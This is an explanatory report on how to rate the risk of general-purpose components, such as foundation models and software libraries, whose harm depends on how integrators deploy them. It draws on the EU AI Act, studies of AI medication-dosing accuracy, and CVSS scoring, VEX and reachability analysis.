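# Rating the risk of a general-purpose component whose harm depends on how it is integrated

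## What a risk rating of a component has to summarise

A component is a part that its maker supplies for others to build into larger systems. Examples include software libraries, the statistical models that banks use to judge loans, and research results that other laboratories use. The newest large group is foundation models, which are AI models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Companies, security teams and regulators rate the risk of components to decide which ones deserve attention. A rating may be a number, a tier or a single word, but it has to summarise many uses, because the harm a component can do depends largely on what people build with it.

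The same foundation model can be used in a tool that drafts marketing text and in a system that recommends medicine doses. Drafting marketing text is an ordinary job for such a model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classed 80% of the Claude conversations that produced marketing content as work. If the model writes a bad sentence, an editor will usually remove it, and if nobody does, the likely result is an embarrassing advertisement.

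The dosing system enters a field where mistakes already do great damage. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports that medication errors cost about $42 billion a year worldwide and that preventable harm from medicines affects around 5% of patients, with more than a quarter of cases severe or life-threatening. For *User Beware* (2026), Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six freely available AI tools for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients with failing kidneys. The answers matched the medical literature 63% of the time on average. When an investigator repeated a question to the same tool, the recommended daily dose varied by as much as 1000%, which on the study's measure means the highest dose was eleven times the lowest. The tests date from mid-2025 and developers have since replaced those models, so the exact rates are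 out of date. Hambrick and colleagues' more lasting point is that variability may help in creative work, but clinicians need answers they can reproduce.

So a copywriter may value the same property that makes the model dangerous in a hospital. A "low risk" label would mislead the hospital, a "high risk" label would put the marketing firm through unnecessary reviews, and a "medium risk" label would be wrong for both.

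### Severity, likelihood and risk

An integrator is the person or organisation that builds a component into a product or process. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the EU AI Act's definitions, calls an integrator of an AI model a "downstream provider" and an organisation that uses the finished system a "deployer", though one firm can be both. The Act's recitals, collected in *AI Act Documents*, treat a model as an essential component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

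Those further parts belong to the deployment context, which is the system, users, data, permissions and safeguards around a component in one use. Context can differ widely even when the task and the model stay the same. Anthropic found that the median chat conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session producing one in Claude Code, its programming tool, contained a single human prompt. With fewer rounds, a person has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

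Severity is how bad the consequences of a failure would be, regardless of how often it happens. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants faults in medical tasks and grades each one by the harm it could do, with S3 as the top grade. A dose ten times too high is graded S3, and one ten times too low S2. Skipping a magnesium replacement is graded S3 when the patient's magnesium level is below 1.0 mg/dL, so the grade for an omission can depend on a laboratory result that the software's maker will never see. No clinician has reviewed the grades, and they describe possible harm rather than what happened to real patients.

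Likelihood is how probable a failure is over some period or number of uses. A single accuracy score is a poor guide to it, because different mistakes cause harm in different products. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) put 230 questions about over-the-counter painkillers to eight language models. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy, at 53.0% and 54.3%, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the doses it should have refused, while GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2%. Integrators can also change these rates. When Kousar and colleagues added a reminder to check the dose, the timing and any missing information, the models approved fewer forbidden doses, though overall accuracy sometimes fell.

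The AI Act and *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both define risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. An older distinction between risk and hazard helps explain why components are awkward to rate. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines a hazard as a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the danger turns into damage. Its example is the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat but a small one to someone crossing on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. Similarly, the risk from a fault in a component depends on how the integrator uses the component.

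Kaplan and Garrick also gave the definition of risk that analysts still cite. They defined risk as the full list of answers to three questions, with one line per scenario: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They objected to multiplying probability by consequence, a common shortcut, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever the products match.

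### Three ways to summarise the harm

The shortcut is still useful for comparing uses of a component, as long as the reader remembers what it leaves out. Write *c* for the component and *k* for a deployment context. For each way *i* that the component can fail in that context, let *pᵢ* be the yearly chance of the failure and *xᵢ* the harm it would do. The expected yearly harm is the sum over all the failures:

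h(c,k) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

Both the chances and the harms can change with *k*. Let n(k) be the number of contexts of type *k*, so a thousand similar marketing tools count as one type with n(k) = 1,000. Anyone who rates the component has to summarise all the values of h(c,k) in a form readers can use, and there are three basic ways to do this.

**The largest value** is max h(c,k) over all *k*, the expected harm in the context where the component does the most. The rater doesn't need to count deployments, and the rating never understates the harm for any integrator whose context the rater considered. The difficulty is deciding which contexts to consider. Safety engineers face the same problem with accidents. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, separate the worst case that is physically possible, however unlikely, from the worst plausible case. Without such a limit, nearly every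 general-purpose component would get the top rating, which is why the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used standard for software flaws, has raters of libraries assume a *reasonable* worst case.

**The weighted sum** adds up n(k) × h(c,k) over all *k* to give the total harm that society can expect from the component in a year. A flaw that costs a few cents in each of a billion devices can outrank one that would wreck a single factory. However, the rater needs to know n(k), which is often unknown.

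**The function itself.** The maker reports how the component fails and under what conditions, and leaves each integrator to work out h(c,k) for its own *k*. This suits traditional safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it may handle frail people who move unpredictably, and in a factory, where it mostly endangers maintenance staff. McDermid and colleagues found it hard to work out every value in advance, even for an electric car motor. A car manufacturer might fit one motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the rear, and analysing all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual car.

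The largest value and the weighted sum both give a context-free rating, one that stays the same wherever people use the component. The function gives a context-dependent rating, so people cannot use it to rank two components until somebody supplies a context.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a component has 1,000 deployments and a 1% chance of failing in each of them in a given year. A failure causes 1 unit of harm in 990 of the deployments, 100 units in nine, and 10,000 units in the remaining one.

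| Type of deployment | Number, n(k) | Cost of a failure | Expected yearly harm in each, h(c,k) | Expected yearly harm of the type | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990 | 1 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 8% |
| Serious | 9 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 8% |
| Critical | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 84% |
| All | 1,000 | | | 118.9 | 100% |

The weighted sum is 118.9 units a year. The largest value is 100, and the median deployment has an expected harm of 0.01. The function is 0.01 × *x*, where each integrator supplies *x*, the harm a failure would cause in its own deployment. All of these correctly describe the same component. The average is about 0.12 units per deployment, which is twelve times the median and not close to any integrator's actual expected harm.

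One deployment accounts for about 84% of the total, so the weighted sum depends heavily on whether the rater counts critical deployments correctly. The sum falls to 18.9 units if the rater has not heard of the critical deployment and rises to 218.9 if the rater believes there are two. Past incidents are little help, because the critical deployment does not fail in 99 years out of 100, and harm in those years averages 18.9 units. A maker could watch its component for decades and honestly report less than a sixth of the true figure.

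The expected values also leave out the spread of outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a single number is not enough to express risk, which requires a whole curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of damage. Paté-Cornell, in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. If the deployments in the example fail independently, there is roughly a 10% chance each year of losing at least 100 units and a 1% chance of losing at least 10,000. If one shared fault makes them all fail together, the expected total is still 118.9, but there is now a 1% chance of losing 11,890 units at once.

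The uniform 1% is probably the least realistic assumption. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents as smaller firms deploy them, found that the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision the firm had probably never consciously made. It argues that because vendors' evaluations specify tasks precisely, they reveal little about how a model will behave for someone who described the job in a sentence. This is one study of one kind of deployment, but if the pattern is common, integrators control much of the likelihood of harm as well as its severity.

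### What the maker knows and what the integrator knows

The information needed to calculate h(c,k) is split between organisations. The maker knows the component's faults better than anyone else. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. The integrator knows the stakes: who the users are, what the output controls, and whether a pharmacist checks the dose before a nurse gives it.

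Developers and deployers each lack information that the other has. Organisations that develop AI systems often have no information about how people may use them, according to NIST, while those that deploy the systems may not recognise that their own uses carry risks the developer did not foresee. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that providers of the most capable models typically cannot see the harms that arise in a particular deployment, although they have a continuing legal duty in the EU to assess risk. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) doubts that any one role knows enough about the whole system. An integrator who has not heard about a fault is in much the same position as the man in Kaplan and Garrick's example, who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox because he did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it.

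Documents can pass on some of the missing knowledge. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how the AI Act requires this for hiring software. The model's provider publishes a summary and gives the software company specific information about the model. The software company then supplies the product to a human resources department with instructions for use. That department sees the output and must be able to explain a decision to a rejected applicant who asks. Both the software company and the department depend on what the model's provider disclosed, and gaps arise in that disclosure. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) would similarly assign each task to whoever has the information or ability to do it, so the downstream developer would establish the specific context of use.

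Neither side can easily count the deployments. A maker that runs the model on its own servers comes closest, because it can look at the traffic. Anthropic (2025) sorted a million records from August 2025 of businesses using Claude through its programming interface. About 44% matched computer and mathematical tasks, and the least common 80% of task categories made up only 10.5% of use. A dosing system would probably fall among those less common categories, so a maker that judged importance by volume would overlook it. The records also don't show what happens after the model produces its output. In 77% of them the business had automated the task, an arrangement Anthropic describes as sending the output directly to end users or other software. When integrators download a model and run it themselves, the maker has no traffic to look at.

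### The decisions a rating serves

People use ratings to decide whether to release a component, what to fix first, how closely to review something and whom to regulate, and these decisions need different summaries of risk.

A maker decides once, for every context, whether to release a component, and may find the decision hard to reverse after others have copies. The weighted sum and the chance of very large losses together suit this decision best. The maker can also release the component with conditions. If the licence in the example barred the critical use, and everyone obeyed it, expected harm would drop from 118.9 units to 18.9, and 999 deployments would still go ahead.

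An integrator deciding what to fix first cares about its own h(c,k). If the published rating is the largest value, 100, it is ten thousand times too high for 990 of the 1,000 integrators, and they may well put off repairs that matter more to them. The maker's engineers, by contrast, should ask how far each repair would lower the weighted sum. Repairing a fault that appears only in ordinary deployments could lower that sum by at most 9.9 units.

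NIST advises giving the most urgent attention and the most thorough process to the risks that are highest in a given context of use, and halting development and deployment where the risk is unacceptable. An integrator can follow this advice because it knows the context, but someone reviewing a component before anyone has built anything with it does not. The largest plausible harm is then a sensible default for deciding how much review the component needs, because too much review wastes staff time, whereas too little may let a dangerous fault through.

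Regulators need to know who can reduce the harm. If the maker in the example halved the failure rate everywhere, harm would fall by about 59 units a year. If only the critical integrator halved its failure rate, perhaps by having a person check each output, harm would fall by 50. If the regulator could identify that integrator, a rule for it would achieve most of the benefit without affecting the other 999.

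EU law has concepts for both approaches. The AI Act defines the "intended purpose" of an AI system to include the specific context and conditions of use. For general-purpose models, it defines "systemic risk" as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a large effect because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to society. Roughly, n(k) measures reach. Bengio and colleagues report that risk tiers for general-purpose AI are based on some mix of capabilities, impact, computing power and reach, and that crossing a threshold triggers specific duties. Researchers still dispute whether safety can be a property of a model at all. Bengio and colleagues say one of the main open problems for policymakers is determining which organisations along the chain are best placed to reduce each risk.

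## Scoring a software library for its worst plausible use

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws in software and hardware from 0 to 10. It dates from 2004 and belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in how a component behaves that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information, integrity that the information is trustworthy, and availability that the service keeps running.

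CVSS scores individual flaws, so a library with three known flaws has three scores and no overall rating. Those scores can still matter a great deal to the library's users. The payment card industry added CVSS to its security standard in 2007, and merchants who process cards have to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more.

Version 3.1 has three groups of questions, or metrics. Base metrics describe properties of the flaw that stay the same over time and in every user's environment. Temporal metrics cover things that change, such as whether anyone has published working attack code. Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation's systems. In the specification, FIRST divides the work according to what makers and integrators each know, so vendors usually fill in the base metrics and user organisations fill in the environmental ones. Usually only the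 base score becomes public.

A vendor publishes one base score for all its customers, so the score cannot depend on any customer's circumstances. FIRST therefore bases the score on the reasonable worst-case impact across environments. This comes close to the largest value of h(c,k) from the previous section, although CVSS ranks flaws by judgement and does not estimate expected harm.

### The version 3.1 equation

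An analyst makes eight choices about a flaw. Seven have fixed numerical values, and the eighth, Scope, determines which version of the equation applies.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
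| Privileges Required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction | Whether another person has to take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality | How much secrecy the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity | How much trustworthiness the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
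| Availability | How much of the service the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

When Scope is Unchanged, the calculation is:

ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack Vector × Attack Complexity × Privileges Required × User Interaction

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a cap of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

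ISS stands for impact sub-score. If Impact is zero, the base score is zero however easy the attack is. When Scope is Changed, Impact is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵. In that case, the analyst also multiplies the sum of Impact and Exploitability by 1.08 before applying the cap, and uses a Privileges Required value of 0.68 for Low and 0.5 for High.

The four exploitability values multiply, so a single difficult condition lowers the whole term. The three impacts have diminishing returns, so one High impact gives an ISS of 0.56 and three give only 0.915.

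Constants such as 8.22 and 6.42 reflect judgments of severity, not measurements. Members of FIRST's CVSS working group described real vulnerabilities with the metrics and sorted them into severity levels. They then worked with the firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the constants until the equation roughly reproduced that sorting. FIRST labels scores from 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 and up Critical.

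### One image library, four scores

Someone scoring a flaw in a library often cannot know how other programs use the library. In this case, FIRST instructs that "the analyst should score for the reasonable worst-case implementation scenario" and, when possible, write down the assumptions.

FIRST's example is a library that converts images between formats and has a flaw that a malicious image can trigger. Many programs accept images from strangers over a network, and some would pass them to the library unchecked, so the analyst sets Attack Vector to Network. The library might run with ordinary or high privileges. The analyst assumes high privileges, which would let an attacker who exploits the flaw do more damage, and so rates all three impacts High.

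FIRST gives no numbers for this part of the example, but the equation supplies them once the remaining metrics have values. Suppose that the attack is simple, that the attacker needs no account and no help from a user, and that the damage stays inside one security boundary. Then:

ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

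Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

Under the worst-case assumptions, the library scores 9.8, the highest possible for a flaw whose Scope is Unchanged.

For a product that contains the library, FIRST requires that "the score must be re-calculated for that specific implementation". If a product opens only files already on the user's computer, Attack Vector becomes Local and everything else stays the same:

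Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.52

Base score = 5.87 + 2.52 = 8.39, which rounds up to 8.4

If the same product also runs the library with few privileges, so that all three impacts are Low, Impact falls to 3.37 and the score to 5.9. If a product includes the library but never calls the faulty function, an attacker cannot reach the flaw, and FIRST scores it 0.

| Where the flaw sits | Attack Vector | Impacts | Score | Label |
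|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library on its own | Network | High | 9.8 | Critical |
| Product that opens only local files | Local | High | 8.4 | High |
| The same product with few privileges | Local | Low | 5.9 | Medium |
| Product that never calls the function | None | None | 0 | None |

So the same code can be a critical problem or no problem. Even the 8.4 depends on judgement, since if a person has to open the malicious image, a careful analyst would set User Interaction to Required and get 7.8. A merchant working to the payment card threshold of 4.0 would have to fix the flaw in every case except the last. A merchant who saw only the library's published 9.8 would not know if the last case applied to them.

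The written assumptions let integrators check whether a score fits their product, which they can't do from the number alone. For example, the score for an image library might assume "images from an untrusted network". FIRST also lets vendors publish several base scores for one flaw, such as when a newer operating system makes the attack harder. If they publish only one, it has to be the highest.

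### How bad a case is still reasonable

FIRST treats something as reasonable if most informed people would consider it ordinary or usual in the circumstances. The analyst can ignore customers who deliberately switch off security features or use a setting the vendor has said never to use. Any other configuration counts, however rare, so if an attack works only in one particular setup, the analyst assumes that setup.

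CVSS assumes a lot about how integrators might use a component but rather little about what an attacker would do after a successful attack. Analysts may count only outcomes that they are confident an attacker can achieve. In one of FIRST's examples, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends it a specially written request. The flaw scores 7.5, for lost confidentiality alone, because the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker has anywhere to enter the password. If the analyst assumed that the attacker could log in and take over the machine, the score would be 9.8.

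Another difficulty with libraries is deciding where the component ends. FIRST scores a flaw as Local when one program receives a malicious file and passes it to a separate program that contains the flaw, as when a browser saves a document and an office application opens it. The flaw scores as Network if the faulty code is part of the program that receives the data, as a browser plug-in is. An image library could be used in either way, and only the integrator knows which.

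Missing information can also push a score up. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, provides scores for publicly known flaws. According to the April 2024 version of NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, its analysts assume the worst case when a vendor announces a flaw but declines to give the details. This caution about the flaw itself adds to the caution about how people use the component. A vaguely described library flaw could therefore get a very high score for two unrelated reasons, and that score would look the same as one based on full information.

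NVD also doesn't score combinations of metrics that have no impact, because the programme that catalogues vulnerabilities counts only flaws that have an impact. That is sensible for a list of flaws, but an integrator whose own product would score 0 won't find that score in NVD.

### How consistently people choose the metrics

FIRST intends the score to be the same whoever works it out. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with an online survey of 196 CVSS users. Each person scored four of eight items from written descriptions. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, which experienced users had told them often cause arguments, and compared the answers with FIRST's published guidance.

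Scoring two of the flaws, like scoring the image library, required deciding whether malicious content from the internet makes an attack Network or Local. FIRST classifies a flaw in the Chrome browser as Network, and about 70% of participants agreed while 30% chose Local. It classifies a flaw in the document reader Adobe Acrobat as Local, and about 60% agreed while 40% chose Network. In the image library example, choosing Local instead of Network lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.4.

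People also disagreed about User Interaction. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, the attacker plants code on a web page, and the code runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did.

Participants agreed least about Scope. For each of the five flaws for which the study examined it, roughly 60% chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed, although FIRST's guidance points to Changed for two of them and Unchanged for the other three. The flaw seems to have had very little effect on their answers. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), every Scope result was below 0.1. "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. A Changed Scope would also raise the score of the product that opens local files from 8.4 to 9.3, moving its label from High to Critical.

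Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original items without new information, and 68% of them put at least one item at a different severity level. Two of the four items in this follow-up were weaknesses, such as a server that reveals its version number, that some participants did not regard as vulnerabilities. But ratings also changed for the Acrobat and cross-site scripting flaws, where 25 of the 59 repeat ratings were at a different level.

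Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Participants who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read them. One participant described arbitrarily choosing a Physical attack vector to force a Low score. The researchers recruited volunteers through mailing lists, Reddit, news articles and personal contacts, so the participants may not represent everyone who publishes scores. But about half rated their own knowledge of version 3.1 as advanced or expert, so it is hard to blame the results on beginners.

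The study probably understates the problem for libraries. Wunder and colleagues chose Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope partly because these metrics depend least on context. Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the three impact metrics depend much more on how someone has installed the software and what data it handles, which would have taken too long to describe in the survey. Participants still complained about missing context 67 times for the impact metrics, compared with 8 times for Attack Vector, 3 for User Interaction and 9 for Scope. Someone scoring a library on its own lacks the same details about installation and data. The worst-case rule might help by having everyone make the same assumption, but the survey did not test it.

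### Whether the equation reflects expert opinion

According to Wunder and colleagues, Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued in 2018 that the CVSS formula has no empirical or theoretical justification, and that companies misuse the base score as a direct rating of risk. In 2021 they added that CVSS does not account for context or for consequences to human life, for example when the flaw is in a medical device.

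Spring then helped to test the formula in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022). Twelve experts from the CVSS working group compared the severity of the 66 combinations of metric values that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in NVD, and a voting procedure merged their judgements into a single set of constraints. Many scoring systems could satisfy those constraints, so Mell and colleagues found the one closest to the official version 3.1 scores and measured how far apart the two were.

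The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. When the researchers repeated the calculation with eleven of the twelve experts, the largest gap rose to about 0.52. FIRST's specification allows a deviation of 0.5 points from the intended severity level, and Mell and colleagues measured 0.20. They concluded that the security community can use the equation without understanding its inner workings.

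This is a good but narrow answer to the charge that the formula is arbitrary. The experts maintain CVSS themselves, so the study shows that the equation reproduces its makers' opinions. It does not test whether flaws with higher scores do more damage. The experts also started from metric values that had already been assigned, so the study did not test the step where Wunder and colleagues found problems. Together, the two studies suggest that the arithmetic is a minor source of error. The equation typically differs from expert opinion by about a tenth of a point, while one disputed choice of Attack Vector can change a score by 1.4 points.

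### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST left the rule for libraries almost unchanged in version 4.0, released on November 1, 2023. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats the image example, including the score of 0 for a program that never calls the faulty function.

FIRST's new specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), drops the Scope metric. Analysts now rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any subsequent systems that the attack also harms. If a flaw in a virtual machine lets an attacker delete files on the computer that hosts it, the virtual machine is the vulnerable system and the host is a subsequent system. Under version 3.1, the analyst would have marked Scope as Changed and recorded only the worse of the two outcomes.

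Analysts still need to decide where one system ends and the next begins. FIRST treats a database that serves only a smart speaker as part of the speaker, but a database that served several products would presumably count as a separate system. So for a component, the line between the two sets of impacts can depend on what integrators have built.

Scores also have new names that show which metrics went into them. CVSS-B uses the base metrics alone, so it isn't adjusted for any particular organisation. CVSS-BT adds information about threats, CVSS-BE adds the user's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all of them. When a user leaves the other metrics blank, version 4.0 assumes that attackers are already exploiting the flaw and that the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability are all highly important to its owner, whereas version 3.1 assumed medium importance. Information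 about threats can therefore only lower the score, which FIRST presents as an answer to complaints that many base scores are too high.

The biggest technical change is that a ranking by experts has replaced the equation. Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of metric values, or vectors, and only 101 possible scores. FIRST's working group built the new system in several steps:

1. They gathered the 15 million vectors into 270 sets of roughly similar severity.
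2. Experts compared the sets with one another and judged which was more severe.
3. The Elo method, which ranks chess players from the results of their games, turned those comparisons into a single order.
4. Members marked where Low becomes Medium, Medium becomes High and High becomes Critical.
5. The group fitted the sets within each band to the scores available there, so that sets with similar Elo points shared a score.

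To score a flaw, a calculator looks up the score of the most severe vector in the flaw's set, then subtracts a little depending on how many steps below that vector the flaw is. This avoids fitting an equation to opinions after the fact, but it depends just as much on who gives the opinions. Five of the working group's more than 30 members marked the boundaries between severity levels, and FIRST averaged their answers.

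The new method can change scores substantially. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw that reveals the administrator's password to someone with an ordinary account on the machine scored 7.8 under version 3.1 and scores 8.5 under version 4.0. The score for a flaw in the MySQL database fell from 6.4 to 5.1. The gap between the two scores more than doubled although neither flaw had changed, so comparing scores from different versions is risky.

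Vendors can now also attach an optional rating called Provider Urgency, which doesn't affect the score. FIRST describes a supply chain that runs from the library's maintainer through the operating system's distributor and other vendors to the consumer. Anyone along the chain may give a rating, but FIRST considers the last vendor before the consumer best placed to do it. In effect, FIRST concedes that a library's maintainer is usually too far from the harm to judge how urgent a repair is.

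### Severity as a common starting point

FIRST's main defence against its critics is that the base score measures severity, not risk. Since version 3.1, FIRST has stated in its documents that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes a process in which a vendor issues a base score for a reasonable worst case with no protections in place, and consumers then refine it. On this view, the image library's 9.8 is correct, but it would be a mistake to keep that score for a product that opens only local files. A shared initial score also lets vendors and customers discuss the same flaw in the same terms before anyone has investigated a particular product.

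The distinction is not clean, because FIRST uses "severity" more broadly than this report does. The Attack Vector metric gives a higher score to flaws that attackers can reach over a network, which FIRST justifies by saying that more people could attack them. The number of potential attackers affects how likely an attack is, not how bad it would be. A base score therefore reflects some likelihood, but not enough to be treated as a measure of risk.

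The base score also leaves out some of what ordinary people mean by severity. CVSS 4.0 added ways to record that a flaw could injure someone, but a vendor's safety rating is optional and does not affect the score. Otherwise, the organisation using the product has to record the danger. If a manufacturer puts the image library into a hospital scanner, the library's base score stays the same.

The defence also depends on users adjusting the base score, and many of them don't. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 55% used the optional scores at work, although 70% wanted to adapt the base score with at least one of them. Respondents also used CVSS to decide which flaws to deal with first (59%) and to assess risk (56%). The survey could not show whether the base score determined those choices, but many worst-case scores probably enter decisions unadjusted.

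Most participants still found CVSS useful. "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring," one of them wrote. For components, the questions are probably more useful than the score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the vector, which lists the answer to every question. An integrator that disagrees with the assumption about the network can change that one answer and recalculate the score without reinvestigating the flaw.

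## Re-scoring the same flaw in each product that contains it

An integrator can't tell from the published score for a library's flaw what to do about that flaw in its own product. Organisations can rarely fix every vulnerability. *Prioritizing patching*, Wixey's article for the security firm Sophos, cites research that the median organisation can fix about 15% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. Five tools can help an organisation choose which ones to fix.

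| Tool | Input | Output | Does the output differ between products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental metrics | The base score's vector and facts about the organisation's systems | An adjusted score from 0 to 10 | Yes |
| VEX statement | A supplier's analysis of its own product | Whether the flaw affects the product, often with a reason | Yes |
| Reachability analysis | The product's code and the name of the faulty function | Whether the product can call that function | Yes |
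| EPSS | Data about the flaw and past attacks | The chance of exploitation in the next 30 days | No |
| SSVC | Answers about the flaw and the organisation | One of four actions | Yes |

### Overriding the vendor's answers

The environmental metrics in CVSS let an organisation replace the vendor's values with its own. In Wixey's example, a component has no login by default, so the vendor sets Privileges Required to None. An organisation that requires a password for the component can change that to Low or High, which lowers the score.

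Organisations can also record how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system matter to them. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives the example of screens that show a cafeteria's menu. The menu is public, a false one does little harm, and employees can ask the staff about lunch if the screens go dark, so the guide rates all three requirements Low.

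A single protection may change the score very little. In the guide's example, a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device scores 9.3 under version 4.0. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a system that blocks known attacks lowers it to 7.7. If the organisation also restricts what users can do and limits the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the score falls to 1.0.

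FIRST doesn't specify which protections justify which changes. Since CVSS users often disagree about Attack Vector, two firms with identical firewalls could easily get different scores. Firms also need an accurate inventory of their systems. FIRST concedes that a typical inventory is far from up to date, but argues that some data is better than none.

There is little good evidence on how often organisations fill in these metrics. FIRST's guide describes using them without threat information as "rare", and Wixey found it unclear how widely organisations had adopted them. The closest measurement comes from a survey by Wunder and colleagues, in which 55% of respondents used optional scores, but that figure doesn't separate environmental from temporal metrics or show how many flaws each respondent adjusted.

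### Statements from suppliers

A supplier that has investigated a flaw in its product can publish its findings for all its customers. The usual format is the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), which software can read. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) describes three of its main fields: the product, the vulnerability, and a status that shows whether the vulnerability is active in that product.

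A supplier that declares its product "not affected" can choose a reason from a fixed list. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published five in 2022:

- The product does not contain the component.
- The product contains the component but not the faulty code.
- The product never runs the faulty code.
- An attacker cannot control the faulty code.
- Protections built into the product already stop the attack.

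When a supplier says a product is safe despite containing a flawed component, the supplier's reason helps a customer judge whether that will stay true. *SCARVA* (2026) describes a case in which the database MongoDB contains flawed code from Brotli, a compression library, and has a path to that code, but the default configuration never selects it. A supplier might reasonably report that the default product is safe, but a customer who changed the setting would be exposed.

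*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can judge whether a flaw in a dependency affects a project. The researchers reviewed five cases in which the model GPT-5.5 gave configuration as the explanation and human experts had chosen "code not reachable". In four of them, both explanations were defensible, because the faulty code was never reached under the default settings but could be under others.

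VEX is also only a way of communicating. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) points out that VEX does not verify anything and that somebody still has to do the analysis. The paper argues that VEX moves that burden from the customer to the supplier.

### Checking whether the product calls the faulty code

Reachability analysis automates part of the supplier's investigation. A tool builds a call graph, which maps each function in a program to the functions it calls. It then follows the calls from the places where the program begins running. If no path leads to the faulty function, the tool reports the flaw as unreachable.

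Most ordinary scanners skip this step and flag any product that lists a vulnerable version of a library. Several recent studies have measured how many of those flags matter. The largest, *From Noise to Signal* (Pu, Ying and Gu, 2026), traced 27 flaws through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages.

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, checked by hand | 113 flagged flaws in 16 Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby projects | 9 confirmed (8%) |
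| Zhou and colleagues, checked by a tool | 121 flagged flaws in 12 Go projects | 31 reachable (26%) |
| Shi and colleagues, checked by experts | 75 cases from 35 Python, Java and Go projects | 22 truly affected (29%) |
| Pu and colleagues, checked by a tool | 27 flaws across 34 million npm package versions | 32% of potential impacts reachable |

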